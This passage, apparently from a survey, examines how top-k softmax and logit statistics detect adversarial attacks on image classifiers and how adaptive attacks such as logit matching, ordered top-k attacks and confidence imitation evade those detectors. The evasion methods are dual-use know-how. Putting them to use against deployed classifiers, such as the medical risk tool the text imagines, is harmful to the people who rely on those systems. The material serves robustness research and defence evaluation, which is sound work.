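| Alarm if | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any detector objects | 100 | 26,573 | 0.4% |
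| a majority objects | 98 | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| all detectors object | 95 | 2,398 | 3.8% |

With the majority rule, a person would have to examine about 76 flagged images for each attack found. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 98/7.4, or about 13. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so they remain low even after an alarm. At the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real attacks.

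If one image in ten were an attack, about 60% of the majority rule's alarms would be real. A detector like this may therefore be useful where attacks are common, or where a false alarm does little harm, such as when it only triggers a second automatic check. It would be a poor basis for blocking a customer's account.

### Two attacks on HOLMES

Wen also considered attackers who know about HOLMES. One attack tried to fool the classifier and one detector at once. It succeeded on 20% of MNIST attempts, with an average L2 change of 11.06 instead of 1.23, and on 58% of CIFAR-10 attempts, with a change of 1.305 instead of 0.235. The majority rule still caught 98% of the successful MNIST examples and 88% of the CIFAR-10 ones, so about 7% of all CIFAR-10 attempts got through. When Wen tried to fool more than one detector, the search did not converge, and Wen concluded that HOLMES was robust against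 such attacks.

The other test used a simpler attack that ignored the detectors and only raised κ. The table shows how often the majority rule caught these attacks on CIFAR-10, with columns for detectors that Wen trained on attacks with different values of κ.

| κ of the attack | Trained at κ = 0 | Trained at κ = 6 | Trained at κ = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
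| 12 | 36.3% | 72.5% | 99.6% |

At κ = 12, the original system missed almost two thirds of the attacks. On MNIST it missed 57%. The majority rule misses an attack only when at least two of the three detectors accept it, so many images must fool two detectors, and the earlier search was too weak to find them. The search was also weak against the MNIST classifier itself, fooling it on only 31% of attempts, while the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it every time.

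Retraining on attacks with a higher κ restored the detection rate, but only for attacks up to about the κ used in training. Detectors trained at κ = 6 caught nearly all attacks at 8 but many fewer at 12. Wen tested no attack above 12, so the last column doesn't cover an attacker who chooses 18. Retraining also makes the detectors flag wider gaps, which are more common in untouched images. Wen noticed a slight increase in false alarms but gives no figure. A higher κ also makes the attack easier to see. At κ = 12 the changes were about twice as large as at κ = 0, and on some digits a person could see them.

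### Attacks that go well past the boundary

Many attackers, including those who use PGD, have no reason to stop at the boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) compares attacks that differ in this respect. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary and steps just across it, while the basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random starting point. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for a small neural network trained on the logits.

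| Images to detect | MSP | Network trained on logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| Errors caused by a black patch | 0.676 | 0.698 |

The DeepFool results fit the near-tie argument well. DeepFool's adversarial examples had an average top probability of 54%, and MSP detected them better than the trained network did. But MSP did far worse than guessing on examples from the basic iterative method, as it did on PGD examples in Kalita and Singh's tests.

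The trained network scored 0.979, so the logits of these images still contained useful information. However, its training set included 700 examples from each attack in the table, so the result doesn't measure how well it would detect a new attack.

An attacker can also push an attack that normally stops at the boundary further, for example by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) found that as κ increased, the detection AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 fell to around 0.5 or below for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

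An attacker with enough freedom to change an image can produce logits far beyond those of any real photograph. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) call such images over-optimised adversarial examples. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 labelled it "radio", then kept altering it.

| Image | Highest logit | Second-highest logit | Top probability |
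| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, "arctic fox" | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
| Attacked, "radio" | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| Attacked further, "radio" | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Attacked further still, "radio" | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

No untouched image in the ImageNet validation set had a logit above about 52 on this network, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The softmax probabilities don't show the difference between attacked and untouched images, because the top probability rounds to one for all three attacked images. A rule that flags small gaps between the top classes would therefore rate these predictions among the safest.

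The same researchers also raised the logits of two wrong classes together, which kept p1 between 0.5 and 1. Top logits of 300.4 and 300.0 give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 if all the others are far lower, and so do top logits of 3.4 and 3.0. The gap rule might catch an image attacked this way, but neither the gap nor the probabilities would show how extreme its logits are.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) proposed an upper limit on the highest logit. Each class's limit is the 75th percentile of the top logits of its correctly classified training images, plus k times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the percentiles are 15 and 20 and k is 3, the limit is 35. With k = 3, at most 0.07% of untouched images exceeded the limit on any of the five networks tested, about a hundredth of HOLMES's false alarm rate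 on ImageNet.

The researchers estimate that the limit detects 26% of potential adversarial examples on MNIST and up to 89% on ImageNet. Each figure is the share of the range of logit values that lies above the limit. If the most extreme attack reaches a logit of 400 and the limit is 40, the estimated detection rate is 90%, even if most attacks stay below 40. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the limit can stay under it, and they recommend it only as a first check that takes little computation.

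Whether the logits rise or fall thus depends on the attack. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's tests on MNIST, the average highest logit was 16.5 for untouched images, 10.8 for the basic iterative method, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. For over-optimised examples, the highest logit rises instead. An operator could combine a minimum gap with a maximum logit with almost no extra work, but this would still miss attacks that fall in the wide middle range where ordinary images lie.

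### Untouched images with small gaps

The near-tie argument also requires that untouched images seldom have small gaps. On the classifiers that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, flagging images with a logit margin below 1 would raise false alarms for 2.4% of untouched CIFAR-10 images and 13.4% of untouched CIFAR-100 images.

Many of these images are ordinary errors, which are usually much more common than attacks. The entropy threshold in *ShiftGuard* flagged 534 errors among 10,000 images. A gap threshold that flagged errors at the same rate on 100,000 images, 100 of them attacks, would flag about 5,300 errors, or 53 for every attack, along with many correct predictions. This does no harm if a person checks every uncertain image anyway, but an alarm shows only that the classifier is uncertain, not that somebody has tampered with the image.

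Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem from a different direction. Their detectors try to measure how close an image is to a boundary in pixels, which a gap in logits indicates only roughly. The simpler of the two makes its own small attack on each incoming image, within the budget that it assumes for the attacker. Let m be the predicted class's logit margin before this attack and m′ its margin afterwards, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The detector estimates the network's sensitivity from the drop, m − m′, and raises an alarm if

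m + m′ ≤ m − m′.

This is true exactly when m′ is zero or negative. The detector therefore raises an alarm whenever its own attack can change the label.

This explains why the method catches attacks so well. If an attacker has moved an image across a boundary within the budget, a change within the same budget can restore the original image, which has a different label. This also explains the false alarms, because many untouched images lie just as close to a boundary. The table gives the results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

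| L2 budget | Attacks detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% |

A budget of 0.5 is still small, since it allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 for each value when spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The false alarm rate was lower for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 9.0% for a budget of 0.1 and 54.8% for 1.0. Training the CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, which moves its boundaries further from typical images, reduced the false alarm rate at a budget of 0.5 from 92.7% to 29.8%, with a detection rate of 98.4%.

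Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who makes the wrong class's margin as large as possible within the budget. This attack would easily defeat a fixed threshold on the gap, but against the simpler detector it never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded in at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet. The tests did not include a more direct attack, which would search for images on which the detector's own ten-step attack fails.

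### A statistic for a whole batch

Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, use the gaps of many images at once. The abstract describes VC as a measure of the dispersion of "sorted softmax outputs", which sounds like a top-k statistic of a single image. The algorithm does something else. It takes the margin p1 − p2 of every image in a batch, sorts these margins from lowest to highest, and compares each one with the next:

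v = ( ln( next margin / (this margin + 0.000001) ) )².

VC is the average of v over the middle 60% of the sorted list. It describes the whole batch and can't identify the attacked images.

If the margins in the middle of a batch are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, neighbouring values are nearly equal and VC is about 0.0001. If they are 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.93, VC is about 0.21. A high VC therefore means the margins are unevenly spread, which often happens when a classifier's confidence has dropped on some images.

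Hemmati and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using only the FGSM attack. As they replaced more images in a batch of 1,000 with attacked ones, accuracy fell and the logarithm of VC rose. The correlation between the two was about −0.94 for both MNIST networks and −0.89 for the CIFAR-10 network. Batches with 5% attacked images already showed a statistically significant difference from clean ones.

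Attacked images with very small margins raise VC only indirectly. If they make up 5% of the batch, they all fall in the lowest fifth of the list, which the average leaves out, but they push other images with fairly low margins up into the middle, which it includes. Blurred photographs or a new camera could also raise VC, so a rise is at best a sign that something about the images has changed.

PGD could have the opposite effect. If it gives most of the attacked images a margin close to one, neighbouring values in the upper part of the list become more alike, and VC may stay the same or fall while accuracy collapses. The strong correlations found with FGSM therefore may not hold for stronger attacks.

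VC also depends on batch size. With ten times as many images, neighbouring margins are about ten times closer together, and their squared log-ratios are about a hundred times smaller. Operators should therefore compare VC only between batches of the same size.

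## What the order of the top classes reveals, and how attackers set it

The gap between the top classes and the top-k spread depend only on the sorted probabilities. The order of the classes, meaning which class has each probability, can add information. The attack that changed the cat photograph's label left the sorted probabilities almost the same but changed the order from cat, dog, fox to dog, cat, fox. Seeing "cat" in second place gives a clue to what the photograph shows.

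### Why the true class often comes second

When a wrong class becomes more probable than the true class, the true class drops to second place. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves it there.

The class that overtakes the original top class need not be the runner-up. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that chooses its targets by dividing each class's logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient, which measures how fast a change to the image can close the gap. In the cat photograph, "dog" trails by 1.5 and "fox" by 3.0. If the gradient lengths were 3 and 10, the estimated distances would be 0.5 and 0.3, so "fox" would be the easier target even though it started third. After a minimal attack, "cat" would still rank second.

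Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how far the original class falls in the ranking after an attack. On MNIST, DeepFool never pushed it below second place. FGSM, with perturbations large enough to change about 90% of the predicted labels, left it second in 52% of successful attacks on MNIST but only 12% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Wu (2020) made a broader comparison in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded where the true class then ranked among the 1,000 classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack targeted a random wrong class, with either 30 or 1,000 steps for each of nine values of its constant c. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM, carrying over part of each earlier step.

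| Attack | Success rate | True class in top 3 | In top 5 | In top 100 | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 steps | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 25.5% | 37.8% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

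(The average ranks apparently count the top class as 0. Counting from 1, the other figures in the first row would require an average of at least 2.8.)

The longer Carlini-Wagner search found smaller changes to the image and kept the true class nearer the top of the ranking. An attacker who puts more effort into keeping the change small therefore leaves more information about the true class in the ranking. PGD keeps lowering the true class's probability after the predicted label has changed, so the true class usually falls far down the ranking.

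A defender who already suspects a minimal attack could guess that the second-ranked class is the true label. Against PGD, that guess would almost always be wrong. Finding the true class in second place is also weak evidence of an attack, because it often comes second after an ordinary error too.

### Measuring where the true class lands

The usual success rate counts an attack as successful whether the true class falls to second place or to 900th. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, therefore propose the interest class rank, which is the rank after the attack of the true class in an untargeted attack, or of the target class in a targeted one. If the true class ends up 20th, the attack has pushed it out of the top 10 but not the top 30.

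The rank of an image's true class tells us whether that class is in the top k for any k. An average rank over several images doesn't tell us how many of them have the true class in the top k. For example, ranks of 2 and 800 average 401, as do two ranks of 401, but the true class is outside the top 100 for one image in the first pair and both images in the second.

The same researchers use an example with three classes to explain why common attacks move toward the nearest boundary. The true class, A, has a logit of 1.0, B has 0.2 and C has −1.2, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The table shows which direction each attack would move the logits if it could change them directly.

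| What the attack increases | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, as in PGD | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Lead of the strongest wrong class, as in Carlini-Wagner | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Relative log loss | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The first two mostly raise B, which is already the closest rival. Zhang, Benz and their colleagues propose the relative log loss, which subtracts the average log loss over all classes from the log loss of the true class. It lowers A and raises every other class equally. In white-box attacks, it pushed the true class almost to the last rank.

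Attacks built on a substitute model lower the true class's rank much less. When the researchers built ordinary repeated FGSM attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks, the true class ranked only about 15th on average after 20 small steps, and about 40th with larger steps.

Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank*, borrow two measures from research on search engines. In one of their examples, FGSM changed an image's predicted label from "toy poodle" to "miniature poodle", while a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack changed it to "snowmobile". Accuracy counts these errors equally, although the classifier had ranked "miniature poodle" second for the original image.

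The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores a whole list. Its standard form divides each item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the ideal order. Brama and her colleagues adapt both measures to classifiers and use the prediction for the unaltered image as the reference.

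With the cat photograph's original probabilities as relevances, the standard formula gives:

| Order after the attack | Reciprocal rank of "cat" | NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat, dog, fox | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog, cat, fox | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| dog, fox, cat | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| fox, dog, cat | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Only NDCG differs between the last two rows, since "cat" is third in both. All these measures require the true label or the prediction for the unaltered image. A deployed system has neither, so the measures can be used to test how strong an attack or a defence is, but not as live detectors.

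### Is an implausible runner-up evidence of an attack?

A live system can check whether its top classes make sense together. A vehicle ranked just behind a dog breed looks odd, because classifiers mostly confuse similar things. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) compares a network that assigns images to ten broad groups, such as birds and cars, with one that chooses among 253 specific classes. The first was right 96.5% of the time and the second 71.2%. If the second network also picked the wrong group for 3.5% of images, those mistakes would make up only about 12% of its errors.

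However, many attacks also produce plausible labels. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) covers 115,695 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In about 70% of cases, the wrong label was among the top five classes for the original image. About 91% of the attacked images of organisms were still labeled as organisms, and 84% of those of domesticated animals were still labeled as domesticated animals. The groups differ between the two studies, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but these attacks don't seem to cross between broad categories much more often than ordinary errors do. If the true class comes second behind a similar wrong one, the pair looks normal.

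Odd pairs are more likely when an attacker aims for an unrelated class, as with the poodle and the snowmobile. But unaltered photographs produce odd pairs too. The top five classes for the unaltered toy poodle were three kinds of poodle, a cocker spaniel and a seat belt. In another example from Brama and her colleagues, "hay" came second for a photograph of a harvester that also showed hay. If a vehicle is ranked below a dog breed, the dog may just be sitting in a car.

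Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, suggest that detectors might benefit from the nonsensical lists of top classes that many attacks produce, but they report no test of such a detector. One difficulty is that an unaltered photograph can also produce a nonsensical list. In their own example, a vision transformer given an unaltered photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, ranked "shovel" third and "reel" fourth, ahead of "common iguana".

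This clue is also of limited use because attacks are rare. Even if an implausible runner-up appeared in 30% of attacked images and only 5% of untouched ones, seeing one would raise the probability of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Defining "implausible" is also difficult. A thousand classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of top class and runner-up, so even 50,000 untouched images would leave at least 95% of the pairs unseen. Grouping the classes would reduce the number of pairs. Another option is to compare the meanings of class names using word embeddings, lists of numbers that software learns from how people use words. Brama and her colleagues object that similarity depends on the image. A classifier may reasonably rank plants high for an image of a poodle in front of flowers, although the words "poodle" and "plant" are not close in meaning.

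### Pushing the true class out of the top k

Some services show users several likely classes, so an attacker may want to remove the true class from the list entirely. Tursynbek and his colleagues designed kFool to do this.

DeepFool treats the boundary with each wrong class as flat and moves towards the nearest one, which can take the image further from the others. kFool instead looks for a direction that brings it closer to k boundaries at once:

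direction = w₁/‖w₁‖ + w₂/‖w₂‖ + … + wₖ/‖wₖ‖.

Here wᵢ is the gradient of wrong class i's logit minus the true class's logit. Dividing each wᵢ by its length gives every class equal influence. For k = 2, the result points halfway between the two directions. Because the real boundaries curve, kFool takes a step, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the true class is no longer in the top k.

kFool succeeded on more than 99% of images at k = 3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at k = 5 on ImageNet. Its changes were 2.0 to 2.5 times as large as DeepFool's. Their average L2 norm was 0.6% of the image's on ImageNet but 67% on MNIST, which is a large change. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack found changes about half the size of kFool's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but took around 50 times as long.

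Like DeepFool, kFool stops soon after it succeeds. At k = 3, the true class ended up fourth or fifth for about 90% of MNIST images and 94% of CIFAR-10 images. Its logit is probably close to those of several classes above it, because the method searches for a point where the true class ties with all k rivals. At k = 5, six tied classes would each have a probability of at most 1/6. The top-k spread might therefore detect such a minimal attack better than the margin does, but Tursynbek and his colleagues did not test this. An attacker could also continue past the tie.

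The researchers extended kFool to find one pattern of noise that works on most images. With a noise budget of 10/255, a single pattern pushed the original class out of the top three for 67% to 86% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. On networks other than the one used to make the pattern, the rate was 15% to 42%.

### Setting the whole list

An ordered top-k attack goes further and chooses every class in the list. For targets t₁ to tₖ, none of them the true class, the altered image must satisfy

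logit of t₁ > logit of t₂ > … > logit of tₖ > every other logit.

Controlling the order of the top classes can make an attack less conspicuous. Paniagua and his colleagues imagine a tool that rates cancer risk on seven levels, from "extremely high" to "none". An attacker who wants to delay a very high-risk patient's treatment could set the top three to "moderate", "low" and "minimal". An attack that doesn't control the order might produce "low", "very high" and "minimal", which a doctor would find strange.

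Zhang and Wu extended the Carlini-Wagner attack to ordered lists of target classes and compared it with their own method, adversarial distillation. Distillation normally trains one network to reproduce another's probabilities. In adversarial distillation, the attacker chooses the probabilities and alters the image until the network's output resembles them. The attacker gives the first target class a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. The remaining classes get logits near zero, slightly higher if their names are similar in meaning to those of the targets. The attack minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's output and this chosen distribution, plus a penalty on the size of the change to the image.

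The table gives results for random target lists on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 steps for each of nine penalty settings. Sizes are average L2 changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| k | Extended Carlini-Wagner: success | Size | Adversarial distillation: success | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
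| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

Fixing ten classes took a change about seven times as large as fixing one. The ten-class change was still small, with an L2 norm of 3.45. Spread evenly over the photograph, it would shift each colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. At k = 20 and above, both methods largely failed.

Plausible lists of top classes were easier to produce than implausible ones. Adversarial distillation needed an average change of 0.65 when the five targets were the wrong classes with the highest original scores, and 1.47 when they were the five lowest-scoring classes. Checking whether the top classes make sense together would therefore push attackers towards lists that need smaller changes.

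QuadAttacK, by Paniagua and colleagues, can force longer ordered lists of top classes. Because logits are weighted sums of the network's internal features, each condition on the order is a linear inequality in those features. At every step, the method calculates the nearest set of features that satisfies all the inequalities. This is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly. The method then adjusts the pixels to bring the image's features closer to that solution. The table gives the average success rate for random lists after only 60 steps, with the L2 size of the change in brackets.

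| k | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.8% (5.1) | 99.6% (4.6) | 84.8% (5.1) |
| 15 | 94.0% (6.4) | 98.5% (6.2) | 70.6% (6.3) |
| 20 | 25.5% (7.7) | 91.8% (7.8) | 59.6% (8.7) |

On the ResNet-50, adversarial distillation succeeded only 10% of the time at k = 10 with the same number of steps. Lengthening the search to 540 steps reduced QuadAttacK's average change at k = 10 from 5.1 to 1.9.

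*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) extended the tests to k = 30. Its method, RisingAttacK, works directly on the pixels. It calculates how fast each logit changes as each pixel changes, uses these rates to find the combinations of pixels that matter most for the desired order, and solves a series of quadratic programs to combine them. On four ImageNet networks, RisingAttacK consistently did better than QuadAttacK on a measure that combines success rate and the size of the change to the image.

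At their default settings, the earlier attacks may still be detectable from the spread of the top-k probabilities. Adversarial distillation aims for a gap of 0.3 between neighbouring target logits. At k = 5, its invented distribution gives the targets probabilities of roughly 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10. QuadAttacK requires a gap of at least 0.2 in its target features. A detector that flags small logit margins could catch such outputs even when the list of classes is sensible, but an attacker can change these gaps.

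### Matching class frequencies over many images

Defenders can also monitor how often each label appears, and look for sudden changes such as foxes going from 20% of predictions to 60%. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) found that DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all shifted these frequencies considerably in a classifier of spoken commands. They then designed an attack that can keep the frequencies normal or set them to any other values the attacker chooses.

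The attacker sets up a table of probabilities for turning each original class into each other class. Suppose a stream of images contains 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% foxes:

| Original class | Becomes cat | Becomes dog | Becomes fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Dog | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fox | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Every label is now wrong, but the classifier still reports 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% foxes. Every label can be wrong this way only if no class makes up more than half of the stream. If 60% of the images were cats, 60% would need the label "cat", but only 40% belong to other classes, so a fifth of all images would have to be cats that keep their correct label.

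For larger problems, the attacker uses linear programming to find the table that produces the chosen frequencies while leaving the smallest share of inputs with their original label. Some label changes may not be possible within the perturbation budget, so the attack tries every target class for each input and picks randomly among those it can reach, with probabilities from the table. Vadillo and his colleagues closely matched a range of chosen frequencies while fooling the classifier on most inputs.

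The experiments used spoken commands rather than images, and trying every target would take far longer with a thousand classes. The method also matters only if the attacker controls much of the stream, because a few attacks among many normal images would hardly change the class frequencies. Normal class frequencies are therefore weak evidence that a stream contains no attacks.

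## Attacks that change the label and imitate normal confidence

An attacker who can choose the list of top classes can also choose their probabilities. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for fox. An attacker alters the photograph until the output is 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for fox. The label is now wrong, but the sorted probabilities are the same as before, and so is every statistic that doesn't depend on class names. Neither a threshold on such a statistic nor a neural network trained on the sorted probabilities can distinguish the altered photograph from the original.

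The same argument applies to collections of images. If the attacked images have the same distribution of values as the untouched ones, the AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold that flags 5% of untouched images also flags 5% of attacked images.

Top-k statistics can still protect against such an attack only if the attacker cannot reach the second output within the perturbation budget. In the example, the cat logit leads the dog logit by ln(0.90/0.08), or 2.42. The attacker must close this gap to change the label, then open an equal gap in the other direction to imitate the original confidence, for a total shift of 4.84. By the Lipschitz inequality given earlier, the lower bound on the size of the perturbation is twice as large for this shift as for changing the label alone.

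### Choosing the confidence of the wrong class

The attacker can give "dog" the lead that "cat" had by setting κ, the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack, to 2.42. The attack also penalizes larger changes to the image, so the final margin tends to be close to κ. If the attacker draws a different κ for each attack from the logit margins of untouched images, the attacked and untouched images will have nearly the same distribution of margins.

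Raising κ can also help an attack fool networks other than the one it was built on. Carlini and Wagner attacked one MNIST network and tested the altered images on a second network, trained on different images. The share of attacks that also fooled the second network rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. Attackers who must work with a substitute model may therefore produce wide margins even if they don't know of a detector.

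κ sets only the gap between the top two classes. With three classes, a logit margin of 2.42 allows a p1 anywhere from 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the third class. Against a detector that uses more of the output, the attacker can add the detector's score to the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·( ℓ + max(τ − s, 0) ).

Here ℓ is the part of the Carlini-Wagner objective that depends on the logits and κ, s is a score that is higher for more normal images, and τ is a typical value of s for untouched images. The added term is zero once s reaches τ. Carlini and Wagner used this form in 2017 against a detector based on a network's internal features, with τ set to the median score of the training images. They ran the ordinary attack first, then used its result as the starting point for a second search with the added term.

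An attacker with a fixed budget can instead maximise the classification loss minus the detection statistic. *USAD* (2026) uses this attack to test a detector that compares a set of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The formula gives both terms equal weight, so the term with the larger values can dominate the search. If the attack fails, this weighting may be the reason.

It also matters whether the objective uses logits or probabilities. When a classifier is very confident, small changes to the image hardly affect p1. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments, the gradient of a loss computed from probabilities was about 500,000 times larger at the adversarial example than near the original image, so no single value of c suits both places. Someone who tests an MSP detector by putting p1 directly into the objective may see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.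 Setting a logit margin avoids this problem and still controls MSP, because with K classes a margin of κ guarantees that p1 is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−κ)), which is 0.94 for ten classes and κ = 5.

### An early test of imitation

In their 2016 experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested imitation directly. They kept the distance between each attacked image's class probabilities and the uniform distribution within a set range around the mean for correctly classified images, and tried three ranges. Penalties that grew without limit near the edges of the range kept the search inside it, and each search could take up to 1,000 steps.

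| Allowed distance from the mean | Success | Average L2 change | Average L∞ change, in steps out of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no limit | 100% | 0.43 | 21 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 26 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 26 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 39 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that attackers can manipulate the softmax probabilities, but only by making the image "less pathological", since a larger change is easier to notice. They acknowledged that attackers could already evade this detector and suggested combining several detectors.

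Imitating normal confidence made the attack harder with this search, but the experiment probably overstates how much harder. Even without any limit, the attack changed the most affected colour value by 21 steps, far more than the 8 steps that later became a common maximum. The attack also succeeded more often under the strictest limit than under the next strictest, which suggests that the search sometimes failed where a better one would have succeeded.

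### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. The table shows how much evading detection increased the average L2 change for five of the detectors.

| What the detector used | Dataset | Change without a detector | Change that evaded the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
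| Second network applied to the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Variation when parts of the network are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of internal features to those of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Second network applied to an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The two largest changes were close to what a person would notice. But the changes needed on MNIST poorly predicted those needed on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the feature-similarity detector was useless even against an ordinary attack, because it scored 80% of the attacked images as more normal than their originals. The random-variation detector did best, increasing the necessary change about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the changes were still imperceptible.

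The attacks on that detector also show how easily an evaluation can go wrong. The first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The detector measured variation in the probabilities, which gave the attack's search unhelpful gradients. A later attack sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and targeted the logits of all of them together. It succeeded 98% of the time.

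None of the ten detectors was a top-k statistic, and the one by Hendrycks and Gimpel analysed pixels. The results are therefore indirect evidence about top-k statistics. They are not encouraging, though, because most of the detectors had access to much more information than a few class probabilities.

### Copying the logits of a real image

Later attacks tested logits directly by targeting a 2019 detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's logit lead over each other class falls. The detector raises an alarm if the fall is unusually large. This works against standard attacks because noise reduces the lead much more for their images than for untouched ones. To use invented numbers, an untouched image's lead might fall from 2.4 to 2.3, while a PGD example's might fall from 15 to 10. An attack that stops at the boundary might go from a lead of 0.01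 to a deficit of 3, because the noise pushes the image back into its original class.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, concluded that a successful attack had to meet two conditions. The image had to withstand noise as well as an average untouched image, and the classifier's confidence in it could be no higher than normal. Their attack picks an untouched image of the target class and alters the cat photograph until its logits match those of that image:

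minimise ‖ logits of the altered image − logits of the chosen image ‖².

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacks with one kind of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, the detector caught none.

Logit matching is a severe test for top-k statistics because it copies all of them, for any k, along with the order of the classes. If the attacker matches the logits of a real photograph of a dog, the runner-up will be a class that real dog photographs produce, so a check for implausible pairs of classes will not detect the attack.

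Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, developed a similar attack that matches the average logits of the target class. They also replaced the detector's fixed rule with a small neural network trained on the logits with and without noise. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 5%, again with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Fixed rule | Network trained on logits |
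| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide margin, no attention to the detector | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wide margin that withstands noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitation of normal logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged the imitations less often than they flagged untouched images. Retraining the network on imitations raised its detection rate to 62.7%, perhaps because images that all match a class average are too similar. But when the attackers added the retrained network's score to their objective, detection fell to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the attack and retraining 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it.

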